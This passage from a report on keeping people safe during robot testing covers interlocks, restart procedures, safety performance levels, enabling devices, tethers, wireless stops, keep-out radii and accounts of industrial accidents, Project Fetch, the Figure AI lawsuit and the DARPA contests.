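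A colleague outside should be able to see the technician wiping the lens and know how to free them. In the 1984 accident, the robot stalled against the operator's chest and kept pressing. A worker at the next station, who could not see him, heard his air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. Colleagues then struggled with the robot's hand-held controller, and the plant's director of manufacturing freed him with a controller from another robot. In Urada's accident, too, colleagues did not know how to stop the robot.

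Next, the technician leaves, closes the gate and removes the padlock. Someone now has to check that the cell is empty, because the gate switch can detect only that the gate is closed. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* reproduces OSHA's summary of an accident in February 2019. An employee troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door, and the robotic arm then struck and seriously injured them. The summary does not explain why the arm moved, but with the door closed, the interlock no longer prevented it from moving.

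Several devices can help ensure that no one is inside the cell when the robot restarts. A key that the technician takes from the gate and carries inside can block a restart until they bring it back. A second reset button in the far corner makes someone walk through the cell before they close the gate. A scanner can block the restart while it detects a person. Each device has a weakness. For example, a technician may leave the key in its slot, or a colleague may walk in after someone has pressed the far button.

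The reset button belongs outside the fence, where the person pressing it can see the whole cell and nobody inside can reach it. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes the death of an 18-year-old who went into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor in December 2024. The entrance sensors stopped the robot as he walked in. A co-worker, unaware that he was still inside, then reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him. A padlock on the disconnect switch would have prevented the co-worker from cancelling the stop, which the entrance sensors could not do.

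A reset should only make the robot ready to run. Only a separate start command should set the arm moving, preferably after a warning light or horn, so that one mistaken press does not cause movement.

The first cycles after a repair are a small evaluation. According to the OSHA summary in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, a 63-year-old employee adjusted a sensor in a robotic cell in March 2018 and asked the operator to restart the equipment to confirm the repair. The employee watched three robots complete two cycles without incident. During the third cycle, the employee entered one robot's area, and the robot came down and struck them on the head, fatally injuring them.

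The robot may have made the same movement in all three cycles. Even if the aim is to catch an irregular movement, two good cycles are weak evidence, because a fault that appears in one cycle out of ten has an 81 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of not appearing in either. A window or a camera lets the technician watch as many cycles as necessary from outside the fence.

### How many people robots have killed

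The best available US count of robot-related deaths at work is 41 from 1992 to 2017, or about 1.6 a year. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the written descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then checked each case by hand. The census covers all kinds of employers but had no separate code for robots. Layne thinks the search probably missed some deaths because the descriptions were short or used other words.

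The robot was moving under its own power and made direct contact with the person in 32 of the 41 cases. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. The description named the task in 17 of these, and 12 of the 17 involved unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne did not count evaluations separately, so the figures don't measure how dangerous tests are. They suggest that much of the danger comes from short visits to fix something, which are common during tests.

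The study also leaves out deaths outside its dates and borders. Williams and the die-casting operator died before the study period began, the 2018 death came after it ended, and Urada died in Japan. An earlier NIOSH tally, reported in Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, gave 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, about 50% more than the study found, over a shorter period. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a robot or a robot-related death.

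OSHA's own records are harder to count because a keyword search can include irrelevant deaths and miss relevant accidents. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" has 20 entries between January 2019 and February 2024, nine of them marked as fatal. One of those nine deaths was from natural causes. The list also lacks the February 2019 injury to the employee who closed the door, even though that record's title mentions a robotic arm.

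Injuries are much more common than deaths. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims. About 85 per cent were for medical care only, with at most seven days off work. A fifth of all claims involved overexertion and similar strains, for example from lifting parts. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Both figures include non-fatal injuries, so neither is comparable with Layne's.

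None of these sources gives deaths per hour spent inside a cell, which a test organiser would need to compare different ways of entering.

### How reliable a safeguard must be

Engineers grade a safety function, such as stopping the arm when the gate opens, by its performance level. ISO 13849-1, the international standard for safety-related control systems, defines five levels, from a (the lowest) to e. Each corresponds to a range of average probabilities of dangerous failure per hour. A gate switch that jams in the "closed" position has failed dangerously because the arm will keep moving when someone opens the gate, whereas a switch that jams in the "open" position only stops the robot.

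| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 5 to 50 years |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 50 to 170 years |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 170 to 500 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 500 to 5,000 years |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 5,000 to 50,000 years |

The required performance level depends on how severe an injury could be, how much people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they can avoid it. For a serious injury, the general method gives level c if exposure is rare and avoidance is possible, d if only one of these is true, and e if neither is. A prototype that moves unpredictably and that people must approach often may therefore need a higher level than the same arm in production. Where the robot standard specifies a level, that level takes precedence over the general method.

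The rating applies to the whole chain from sensor to motor. Suppose a gate switch has a dangerous failure rate of 0.2 per million hours, the logic unit 0.1, and the relays that cut the power 0.4. The total is 0.7 per million hours, which is within level d. If the designer chooses cheaper relays with a rate of 0.8, the total rises to 1.1 and the function drops to level c, although each part alone is within the range for d.

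The level also depends on the circuit's structure and on how well it detects its own faults. Circuits commonly use two relays in series. If the contacts of one relay weld shut, the other can still cut the power, and a monitoring circuit prevents a restart until someone replaces the faulty relay.

None of the accounts of Williams, Urada, the die-casting operator or the 2018 and 2019 accidents lists a failed gate switch as a cause. Good switches may be part of the reason, since accidents they prevent leave no record. But an interlock with a higher performance level would not have closed the gaps in the 1984 rail or detected the person behind the door in 2019. An organiser who already has a level d interlock will often gain more by checking for other ways in and improving the reset procedure than by paying for level e.

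### What the 2025 standard changed

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is the first major revision since 2011. Its second part covers robot applications and cells. ISO includes functional testing and commissioning among the stages at which operators need safeguarding, so the rules apply to a test cell as well as to a finished production line.

Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, explains that a robot cell is a robot application with safeguards that protect people, and that it need not have a fence. Scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions may provide the protection instead. Nelson Shea chaired the ISO working group but also works for Universal Robots, whose arms often run without fences, so the company benefits from this reading. A cell without a fence must still satisfy the same risk assessment, which includes the risk of thrown parts.

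Much of the revision makes explicit what the 2011 edition only implied. Part 1, which covers the robot itself, now requires more than 20 safety functions instead of a few. Part 2 has separate clauses on preventing people from becoming trapped inside the safeguarded space, on unexpected restarts, and on interlocks that keep the machine stopped until someone resets it. These clauses address the hazards behind the accidents of 2019 and 2024. A mandatory annex sets performance requirements for safety functions, and the standard now covers cybersecurity.

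Nelson Shea says that the second part applies to whoever puts the equipment together, not only to professional installers. On that reading, a laboratory that buys an arm and builds its own cell has to provide a manual that covers the intended use and the limits of the robot's motion. For a research team, that means writing down what the cell is for before other people start using it. Nelson Shea expected ISO to withdraw the 2011 version around spring 2027.

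### Testing the boundary

A robot's safety software can limit where the arm goes, which may let people walk past it without a fence. A tester then needs to check that the arm stays within that limit. COVR's *Test Robot Arm Does Not Overreach Vertical Planes* (2020) gives a simple procedure for a robot that works beside a walkway.

The tester stands a light, movable board on the floor where the boundary runs. COVR suggests a board 60 cm wide and 180 cm high, made of foam or a roll-up banner, so that it visibly moves or falls if the arm hits it. The tester marks target points at heights of 0.45, 1.0 and 1.55 m and programs the arm to go through each one, which it would do if the limit failed. The arm approaches each point once head-on and twice at an angle from opposite sides, making nine straight approaches for each section of boundary. A 3 m walkway has five sections and so needs 45 approaches.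 If a tool sticks out more than 30 cm from the wrist, the tester adds swinging movements, because a long tool can cross the line while the wrist stays behind it.

For each approach, the tester first guides the arm by hand or runs it at reduced speed. If the arm touches the board, it has failed and no fast run is needed. The tester can also skip the fast run if the arm stops more than one and a half times its maximum stopping distance from the board, since it would have room to brake. Otherwise the arm runs at the highest speed that a suitable safety function allows, or at its maximum speed if there is no such limit.

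During the test, the robot has to be in the state in which people will use it. COVR recommends warming it up for an hour and using the same tools and workpieces as in the real application, though the tester may limit the workpieces to the widest and the heaviest. Fitting a longer gripper later would require a new test.

This method suits robots with learned controllers because the tester deliberately commands a crossing, whatever the controller does in ordinary trials. But even 45 successful approaches cover only a small share of the ways an arm can move, so the tester should add the awkward poses identified in the risk assessment.

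The result is also only pass or fail. An arm that stops 2 mm short of the boundary passes, and so does one that stops 30 cm short, but slight brake wear could let the first arm cross the boundary. COVR recommends photographing the stopping position, which gives some idea of the margin. The procedure covers fixed, upright boundaries and robots that do not travel. It cannot show whether the gripper might throw something across the walkway.

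### Bypassing

Posch argues that people tend to bypass safety devices however often their employers brief and drill them. On this view, a fence can make matters worse, because it slows ordinary work and people then find a way in that no switch monitors. The argument fits the 1984 accident well, but it is based mostly on individual accidents, and there seem to be no good figures on how often people bypass the safeguards of robot cells.

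A common argument is that a well-designed cell makes safe entry quick. Suppose a prototype drops a part ten times a day. If each entry with a full lockout takes six minutes, the team loses an hour, and someone may be tempted to tape a spare magnet to the gate switch so that the robot keeps running with the gate open. Switches that respond only to their own coded magnet make this harder, but the team still has a reason to try. If a technician can request a stop, take a key from the gate and be back outside within a minute, the team loses at most ten minutes a day and has less reason to bypass the switch.

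Quick entry can also be dangerous. In the 2024 death, walking in and relying on the entrance sensors was the fastest way to reach the sensor that needed cleaning. A key that blocks a restart would have given better protection and taken little extra time, but it still depends on a control circuit, while lockout physically disconnects the power. OSHA's lockout rule allows other effective measures for minor servicing that is routine and part of normal production. Finding out why a prototype behaved unexpectedly is hardly routine, so a test team should expect to use lockout for that and reserve quick entry for simple, repeated tasks.

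The objection that people bypass slow gates is therefore a good reason to redesign the gates, but a poor reason to remove the fence. The team can also reduce the number of entries. If it logs the reason for each gate opening, it will soon know which entries to make unnecessary, for example by adding a chute that carries dropped parts outside. It can start with sensors, because the people who died in 2016, 2018 and 2024 had all gone in to clean, adjust or clear a fault in one. Where the test allows it, the team can mount sensors so that a technician can reach them from outside the fence.

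## People who must work inside the test area

Some tests need a person within the robot's reach. An engineer may have to stand beside a robot arm to teach it the positions for a task, and a robot built to carry people must eventually be tested with a passenger. With no fence between them and the robot, these people depend on slow movement, switches that stop the robot, and everyone present knowing who is in charge of it.

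### Slow speed and a switch in the hand

In manual mode, a person directs the arm from a hand-held control unit called a pendant, and the arm normally moves slowly. According to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from the machine-safety company IBF Solutions, each application under ISO 10218-2 has its own reduced-speed setting, which may not exceed 250 mm per second. OSHA (1987) cited a 1986 American standard that recommended the same maximum for teaching a robot its program.

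Suppose an engineer takes 0.5 seconds to notice the arm coming and react, and the arm takes another 0.2 seconds to stop. At 250 mm per second, the arm travels at most 175 mm. At 1 metre per second, it could travel 700 mm. The slower arm also has only a sixteenth of the kinetic energy, but it can still crush a hand against a table.

The engineer also needs a way to stop the arm without looking for a button. A startled person may let go of what they are holding or clench it, and nobody can predict which. An enabling device therefore has three positions: released, half pressed and fully pressed. The arm can move only while the person holds the switch half pressed, so either letting go or squeezing hard stops it. As a clenched hand relaxes, the switch passes back through the middle position, so the design must keep the arm disabled until the person has let go completely. Holding the switch half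 pressed only permits movement, and the arm needs a separate command to start.

IBF Solutions lists performance level d as the default for the enabling function and the speed limit, but the lower level c for the emergency stop. The engineer relies on the speed limit and the enabling device the whole time, whereas the emergency stop is a backup that works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button.

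An enabling device has weaknesses too. Holding a switch half pressed for an hour is tiring, which tempts people to tape it in place. Someone concentrating on the gripper may not see the robot's elbow swinging towards them. The device does little to protect a second person who is not holding it, so if two people go in, each should carry one, wired so that the arm moves only while both hold their switches in the middle position.

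While someone is inside the test area, nobody outside should be able to start the robot arm. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) lists this as a safety function called "single-point-of-control". Once someone takes control with the handheld pendant, the robot ignores start commands from the main panel or a remote computer. ANSI, the American standards institute, says the switch that selects manual or automatic mode should also lock in each position, for example with a removable key. An engineer who carries the key inside prevents a colleague from switching the robot to automatic.

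With a learned controller, the start commands may come from a server in another room, so single-point control has to cover that connection too. The enabling device should act directly on the motors, so that the arm moves only while the person beside it holds the switch, whatever the controller commands. If the team needs to see the controller work at full speed, everyone can leave the test area first.

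### Tethers and harnesses

A robot with a slow arm and an enabling device can still fall over, and people nearby often try to catch it. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility Using Variable Diagonal Rail* (2021) prohibits this. In the test, a remotely driven emergency robot climbs over a timber rail, where it may tip. Anyone protecting the robot from a fall must use a belay (a safety rope) from a safe distance. ASTM has since replaced or withdrawn the 2021 edition.

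Humanoid developers can hang the robot from an overhead frame in a similar way. The amount of slack in the rope makes a large difference. If the robot's legs give way and it drops straight down, the peak pull on an elastic rope is

F = W × (1 + √(1 + 2 × k × h / W))

W is the robot's weight, k is the rope's stiffness and h is the slack. An 80 kg robot weighs about 785 newtons. If the rope stretches 5 cm for every 1,000 newtons of pull, k is 20,000 newtons per metre. With 30 cm of slack, the peak pull is about 4,000 newtons, or five times the robot's weight. With 5 cm, it is about 2,300 newtons. Even with no slack, a sudden drop doubles the load, so a frame that can only just hold the robot at rest is too weak.

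Shortening the tether reduces the pull, but a taut tether may hold the robot up and make its balance look better than it is. The tether also reduces the fall zone, but the robot can still swing and its legs may keep kicking, so people have to stay farther away than its limbs can reach at the full extent of the swing.

People who ride robots during tests sometimes need a harness. ISO/TR 23482-1, a technical report on safety tests for personal care robots (ISO, 2020), covers machines that people ride or wear as well as robots that move around them. The rider of a self-balancing carrier can fall with it. If helmets and pads do not reduce the risk enough, ISO recommends a harness hung from a rail or wire above the track, with a pulley that follows the rider. The cable should be elastic, to soften the jerk, and short enough that the rider cannot hit the floor.

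### Wireless emergency stops

A mobile robot would soon tangle or outrun a cable, so the person watching it usually carries a wireless stop button. A wired emergency stop works by breaking a circuit, so a cut cable also stops the robot. A wireless button can keep sending a signal that permits movement, and the robot stops if the signal fails to arrive for a set time. Relying on a "stop" message would be unsafe because interference might block it.

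The delay between losing the transmitter's signal and stopping the robot has to be short, but long enough that brief interference doesn't end a trial. If the transmitter sends a signal every 0.05 seconds and the robot stops after four missed signals, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 20 cm before it starts to brake. A balancing robot should respond to a lost signal with a controlled crouch where possible.

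ISO includes a test of how a personal care robot responds when its wireless control loses contact. A team can run a rough version before each session by switching off the transmitter, then switching it back on and pressing the stop button from the far corner of the hall and from behind a metal cabinet. In each case, the robot should either respond to the button or stop by itself. If two robots share the hall, each button needs a clear label, because someone in a hurry may otherwise stop the wrong robot. A button with a flat battery should not look ready for use.

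### Who does what

During a trial, the person driving the robot looks at a screen and the person running the test watches the clock. Either may miss a technician who has bent down behind the machine. A spotter, who has no other task, is there to notice. A workable division of duties looks like this:

| Role | Main task | Training needed | Stopping and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Starts and drives the robot | The controls and the robot's known faults | May stop it; restarts only when the administrator agrees |
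| Test administrator | Admits people, and starts and ends trials | The test procedure and the site's emergency plan | May stop it; decides when to restart |
| Spotter | Watches for danger with a stop button in hand | How the robot moves when it fails, with practice at stopping it | Stops it without asking anyone |
| Visitor | Watches from a marked place with an escort | A short briefing on where to stand and how to call a stop | May call a stop but never touches the controls |

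Anyone may call a stop. An unnecessary stop wastes a few minutes, but someone could lose a hand if the robot stops too late. It is safer to leave restarting to one person, because whoever restarts the robot has to know where everybody is.

Teams should also check what "operator" means in the rules they borrow. In the ISO report on personal care robots, the operator is the person who changes the program and starts, monitors and stops the robot. The standard for industrial robots uses the word for the working adults allowed into the workplace, a group that could include the spotter.

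ASTM International requires everyone involved in a trial to learn where all the emergency stops are before it begins. In its rail test, the operator cannot see or hear the robot directly and may start driving it while someone is adjusting it. Anyone who approaches the robot must therefore engage the emergency stop first, and the crew must stay in constant contact with the operator until the robot is in place and everyone is clear. People should not stand directly in front of the robot, behind it or within reach of its arm unless it is completely off.

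These rules can conflict with the measurement. ASTM treats any visual, audible or physical help to the robot or operator as a possible fault in the trial. A spotter who shouts "left, left!" to save the robot may spoil the result. The crew can agree on a single word, such as "stop", that does not indicate which way to steer. A trial typically has 10 to 30 repetitions, so spotters are often tempted to help.

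Outside teams may be able to test their robots at NIST's Robotics Test Facility in Gaithersburg, Maryland, but NIST staff must operate the facility. It has 50 test methods for ground, aerial and aquatic robots, and enclosed bays for testing in heat, cold or darkness. Engineers can watch by video and listen remotely, so some do not need to be near the robot.

The arrangement makes sense because the staff know the building and the test equipment, and have seen many other robots fail there. But they may never have seen the visiting team's robot. The team knows, for example, that it lurches when it loses its camera signal, or that its battery takes ten seconds to disconnect. A safety briefing therefore has to go both ways. The laboratory tells the visitors about fire exits and protective shoes, and the visitors tell the laboratory about the robot's hazards.

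### Dummies first, then people

ISO advises testers of personal care robots to work remotely where possible, with nobody near the robot, and to use dummies in place of people. If neither a dummy nor an automated device can replace the human tester, the organisers should carry out a risk assessment for that test. This matters most when a test deliberately causes a collision or makes the robot unstable. For a collision test, the team may disconnect the sensor that detects obstacles.

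A dummy on wheels can show whether the robot stops, and an instrumented one can measure how hard it hits, but neither can show whether a frightened person would step backwards or grab the arm. ISO also warns that few people had tried the report's methods when it was published, and that laboratories could not formally compare their results because there were too few suitable facilities. Passing these tests is useful evidence, but it is not enough to justify putting a frail person in front of the robot the next day.

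*HRI* (September 2025), a British procedure from the Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet), shows how testers can bring in live people gradually. The procedure, available from the University of Lincoln, tests whether a farm robot can detect people and common obstacles, for example in a strawberry polytunnel. The robot must pass an offline detection and tracking test before people take part, and it stays still throughout the test with people. Tests of stopping and collision avoidance come later.

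The track is a straight path 10 to 20 m long and 2 to 4 m wide. The targets include standing dummies 1.6 to 1.8 m tall, a dummy on a trolley, cardboard boxes, and adults in light, dark or high-visibility clothing. Some of the adults carry a tray or box, and something may partly hide them. Each trial follows these steps:

1. The tester places a person or obstacle at a set position and distance within range of the robot's sensors.
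2. If the trial involves movement, the person or obstacle crosses or enters that area.
3. The robot gives a sound or visual signal when it detects something.
4. The tester records whether it detected the target, and the time and distance.
5. The tester repeats the trial with other distances, angles, lighting, obstructions and objects.

A human observer scores the responses, and the detection rate is the number of successful detections divided by the number of trials. Keeping the robot still prevents it from running over a person it fails to detect. However, the procedure has the robot in full autonomous mode, so the team should disable the drive motors instead of relying on the software to keep it still. Detection is also easier for a stationary robot, because driving along a rutted path shakes the camera and makes people come into view more suddenly.

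A robot that detects a person in all 100 trials may still miss people later. If it misses 3 per cent of people, it has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 trials without a miss (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it then meets 50 people a day, it will miss one or two of them daily on average. An overall detection rate can also hide a weakness. If the robot detects all 90 people in the open but only 5 of 10 behind foliage, its overall rate is 95 per cent, although it misses half of the people who are hardest to see. ARRNet calls for a separate rate for each scenario, which would reveal this weakness.

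False alarms do not lower the score, though testers should note them, so a robot that signalled "person" continuously would get 100 per cent. Trials with an empty path would reveal this problem. The dummies are all standing adults, so a strawberry grower might also add people crouching between the rows.

### People as test subjects

Technicians are in a test area to make the test work, while test subjects are there so that researchers can observe or measure them, for example to find out how close a robot can come before people feel uneasy. Subjects often know much less about the robot than technicians do and may assume that someone has made everything safe.

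In the United States, federally funded research on people generally needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to the subjects against the value of the research. Subjects usually have to give informed consent. For a robot study, the researchers explain what the robot may do, how it could hurt someone and what the cameras record. They also have to tell subjects that they can leave at any time without penalty. A company that tests its own product with its own money may fall outside these rules, although workplace safety law still protects its employees.

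Consent is harder to obtain properly when the subjects work for the company, because a junior engineer may not feel free to refuse when a manager asks for volunteers. It is also harder when the experiment depends on surprise. A full explanation beforehand would spoil a test of how people react when a robot suddenly moves the wrong way. Researchers can instead tell subjects that the robot may behave unexpectedly, stage the event at a harmless speed and distance, and explain everything afterwards. A review board can judge whether the results would justify frightening the subjects.

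The speed limit, the spotter and the stop button have to be adequate even if the subject has forgotten everything in the briefing, because signing a form does not make a robot arm less dangerous.

### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) shows how quickly people outside a trial can become part of it. In August 2025, the AI company had eight of its researchers and engineers, none with extensive experience with robots, program robot dogs to fetch beach balls in a warehouse. Anthropic randomly divided them into two teams of four and gave only one team access to its AI model Claude, to measure how much the model helped.

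The team without Claude was sitting at a table, trying to connect to its robot. Across the room, the other team instructed its robot to move forward at 1 metre per second for five seconds, but the first team's table was less than 5 m away. The robot headed towards the people sitting there. The event's organiser grabbed it and switched it off before it hurt anyone or damaged anything.

The organiser's quick reaction is the only protection Anthropic describes. The main text of its account does not mention a barrier between the teams, a spotter or a separate emergency stop. Some of these may have been there, but the robot still got close enough that someone had to grab it. Grabbing a moving robot dog can trap fingers in its leg joints, which is one reason the ASTM rule requires people to engage the emergency stop before approaching.

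The robot executed its program correctly, so a check for lost signals or faulty motors would not have helped. With a speed limit of 250 mm per second, the same command would have moved the robot only 1.25 m. With an enabling device, the operators could have stopped the robot by releasing the device, if they had noticed in time. A low barrier between the tables would have cost very little and worked even if nobody had noticed.

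The people most at risk were looking at their own screens and had no control over the robot coming towards them. When two teams share a hall, each needs the same protection from the other's tests that an organiser would give visitors. The robots also had built-in routines that participants unlocked during the day, including backflips that startled many of the people there. An organiser who tries out such routines beforehand can disable the ones the test doesn't need.

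The second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) involved fewer people. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked on most of the same tasks without a team of programmers. The researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and its moves to the next task. Four tasks that had taken the original Claude team 181 minutes took about ten minutes.

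Limiting the number of people in the test area and the time they spend there reduces exposure. But approving a command protects a researcher less than holding an enabling device, because the approval comes before the robot moves. To judge a command such as "1 metre per second for five seconds", the researcher has to picture the room and remember where the table is, which four people failed to do in the first phase. The researcher still needs a way to stop the robot after approving the command.

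### The Figure AI lawsuit

Project Fetch lasted a day, but employees at a company that develops humanoids may work near prototypes for months. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American firm Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure dismissed him for warning its executives about the danger from its robots.

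Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes much of the complaint. Gruendel alleges that when he arrived, Figure had no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no risk assessment process for its robots. In July 2025, he tested how hard one of them could hit. He says it produced a force twenty times the threshold of pain and, by his calculation, more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He then allegedly told the chief engineer that the company had to immediately move staff further from the robots.

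The complaint also says that a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing next to it and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the steel door. Gruendel says that he pushed for an emergency stop button for the robots in the workplace, and that the company cooperated at first but later more or less abandoned the work. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the suit, adds the allegation that employees stood close to robots without the required barriers or training and without reliable emergency stops.

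Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that Gruendel set up an anonymous survey for reporting injuries and near misses, but some employees brought their concerns directly to him. Gruendel also alleges that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel "for poor performance" and that his claims were falsehoods that it would "thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says he received a raise and a favourable review in July, weeks before his dismissal on 2 September.

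The court could decide why Figure dismissed Gruendel without deciding how dangerous the robots were. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's commentary, explains that one of the California laws in the case protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. Under another, the court presumes retaliation if a dismissal follows within 90 days of a protected complaint, and the employer must then rebut that presumption. Gruendel might therefore win even if his force calculations were too high, as long as his belief was reasonable when he complained.

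## Test tracks, ranges and public demonstrations

Driverless cars and drones cover too much ground to be enclosed by the fences and light curtains of a robot cell. Test organisers instead clear a keep-out zone, an area around the machine that nobody may enter while it can move. They base the zone's size on how far the machine could travel after a fault, then add barriers or a separate way to stop the machine in case the usual stop fails. Organisers cannot clear such a zone on public roads, and they often don't at robot shows. Machines have injured bystanders in both settings and killed one person.

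### A keep-out radius for a ground vehicle

Suppose that a driverless vehicle crosses a test field under radio supervision and the link fails. The vehicle waits for a set time, the timeout, in case the signal returns, and then brakes. The keep-out radius is:

R = v × t + v² / (2 × a) + e

Here v is the vehicle's speed, t is the timeout, a is its deceleration and e is the error in its reported position. At 5 metres per second, with a timeout of 2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle travels 10 m before it brakes and 6.25 m while braking, so the radius is 16.25 m before position error. If the satellite receiver's position can be wrong by up to 3 m and the front bumper is 2 m ahead of the antenna, the radius increases to 21.25 m.

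| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Radius before position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 10 m | 6.25 m | 16.25 m |
| 7 m/s | 14 m | 12.25 m | 26.25 m |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 25 m | 45 m |
| 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | 26.8 m | 44.9 m | 71.7 m |

At low speed, most of the distance comes from the timeout, so a team can save space by shortening it. With a timeout of 0.5 seconds, the radius at 5 metres per second is 8.75 metres. At 30 mph, braking accounts for more of the distance, and wet grass that halves the deceleration adds 45 metres.

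The calculation assumes that the vehicle holds its speed during the timeout. If a faulty throttle accelerates it at 2 metres per second squared for those 2 seconds, it covers 14 m, reaches 9 metres per second and needs another 20.25 m to stop, for a total of 34.25 m. Unlike the indoor separation formulas, this one also has no term for a person walking towards the vehicle, so someone has to keep spectators from wandering forward.

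The radius is measured from the vehicle, so if the vehicle may drive anywhere inside a marked rectangle, spectators have to stand at least that distance outside the rectangle's edge.

### When the stop command fails

A radius of this kind protects people only if the vehicle brakes. If the program that should notice the lost link has frozen, the vehicle may keep going until it hits something or its battery runs out, and at 5 metres per second it covers 300 m in a minute. The organiser therefore needs a cut-off that works without that program.

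*NeoRacer* (2026) describes a model car for teaching that reaches 6 metres per second. A separate microcontroller halts the car if its main computer stops sending commands, for example because the operating system has frozen. If the radio link fails, the microcontroller sets the throttle to neutral and straightens the wheels. But neutral doesn't apply the brakes. If friction alone slows the car at 0.5 metres per second squared, it rolls 36 m from top speed, compared with 9 m if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared.

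*OpenPodcar2* (2026) describes a vehicle large enough to carry a passenger. The experimenter holds a trigger, and releasing it cuts power to the drive motor through a relay. The motor's electromagnetic brake engages when the current stops. A separate stop signal over the network can shut the vehicle down more gently while the electronics still work. The trigger is wired, so the experimenter has to ride in the vehicle or walk within the wire's length of it, which would not suit a fast car.

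Designers cannot always fit a full power cut-off. The fast off-road model car in *AutoRally An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018) has a wireless relay that disconnects the throttle signal, a remote switch to manual control and a software stop. It has no system to cut power to the actuators, because one would have been too large, costly and power-hungry. If the motor controller jammed at full power, all three measures might fail to stop the car.

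Organisers also put a solid barrier in the vehicle's path. An earth bank, or berm, will stop a vehicle even if all its electronics have failed, provided the bank is high and heavy enough. A 1,500 kg car at 30 mph carries about 135,000 joules, so warning tape would not stop it. Where a barrier is impractical, as with a high-flying drone or a rifle bullet, organisers clear the ground and airspace as far as the object could reach.

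### The DARPA contests

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran races for driverless vehicles in 2004, 2005 and 2007. For the 2004 race, DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* relieved teams of supplying a safety vehicle or developing an emergency-stop system, and the agency took over supervision of every vehicle on the route. A team that controls its own emergency stop has a reason to hesitate, because it may lose the prize by stopping.

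The 2007 Urban Challenge put 11 full-size robots on the streets of a closed air base in California alongside human-driven cars. According to *Engineering Autonomous Driving Software* (2014), DARPA's earlier visits to the teams' own sites began with an inspection of the emergency control system. One Texas team's *DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Report* describes a purely mechanical emergency stop that involved no software.

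According to its own account, *The DARPA Urban Challenge*, DARPA released the robots one by one in front of a crowd of thousands on the day of the event. A chase vehicle followed each robot. In *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*, Fletcher, Teller and colleagues write that the driver of the chase vehicle supervised the robot and had two radio commands. "Pause" halted the robot until DARPA judged it safe to continue. "Disable" killed the engine, and the team then had to recover the robot.

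With 11 robots driving on the same streets, a crew that walked out to its own stationary vehicle could have met another team's moving one. DARPA decided when the road was clear and when a team could approach. After Caroline, the German entry, failed to give way, DARPA paused it and Talos, the MIT team's robot, and let members of the MIT team come to the spot. *Caroline* (2014), a report on the German car, adds that two members of that car's team had to accompany the judges at another stop.

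Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions or close calls between robots in six hours. In one, DARPA paused two robots that were facing each other in the same lane, let one drive past, and then released the other. In another, the pause helped to cause the incident. DARPA stopped a robot called Knight Rider so that a faster one, Ben, could overtake it. Ben's software did not handle the resulting lane change, and Ben began to merge into the stationary Knight Rider before DARPA paused Ben as well.

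DARPA remotely paused Caroline and Talos only after they had collided, about three hours into the race. Talos had begun its own emergency stop, but its momentum and Caroline's forward movement brought them together. The second collision, between Talos and Cornell's Skynet, was also at low speed, and Fletcher and colleagues report only minor scrapes. A person in a chase car needs a second or so to notice a problem and press a button, so DARPA could not have relied on those drivers alone to protect anyone standing in the road.

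McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008), in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*, roughly estimated how often robots in DARPA's contest failed. Six of the 11 finalists completed the 60-mile course, some with human help. If failures occur at random, that is about one every 100 miles. The sample is tiny, and a failure may mean that a robot got stuck rather than hit something. Even so, with 11 robots each attempting 60 miles, DARPA could expect several failures in a day, which justified a chase car for each robot.

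In 2015 DARPA held the finals of its Robotics Challenge, in which mostly humanoid robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve and climb stairs within an hour. Operators worked in a separate area from which they could not see the course, over a radio link that DARPA deliberately degraded. The organisers had allowed safety ropes in the 2013 trials but banned them in the finals, so each robot relied on its balance and a wireless emergency stop. Many robots fell, and if one could not get up, its crew could go in and reset it for a ten-minute penalty. Keeping the operators away made the test resemble a disaster site and removed them from the fall zone, although the field crew still had to enter it after a fall.

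### Drone flight areas

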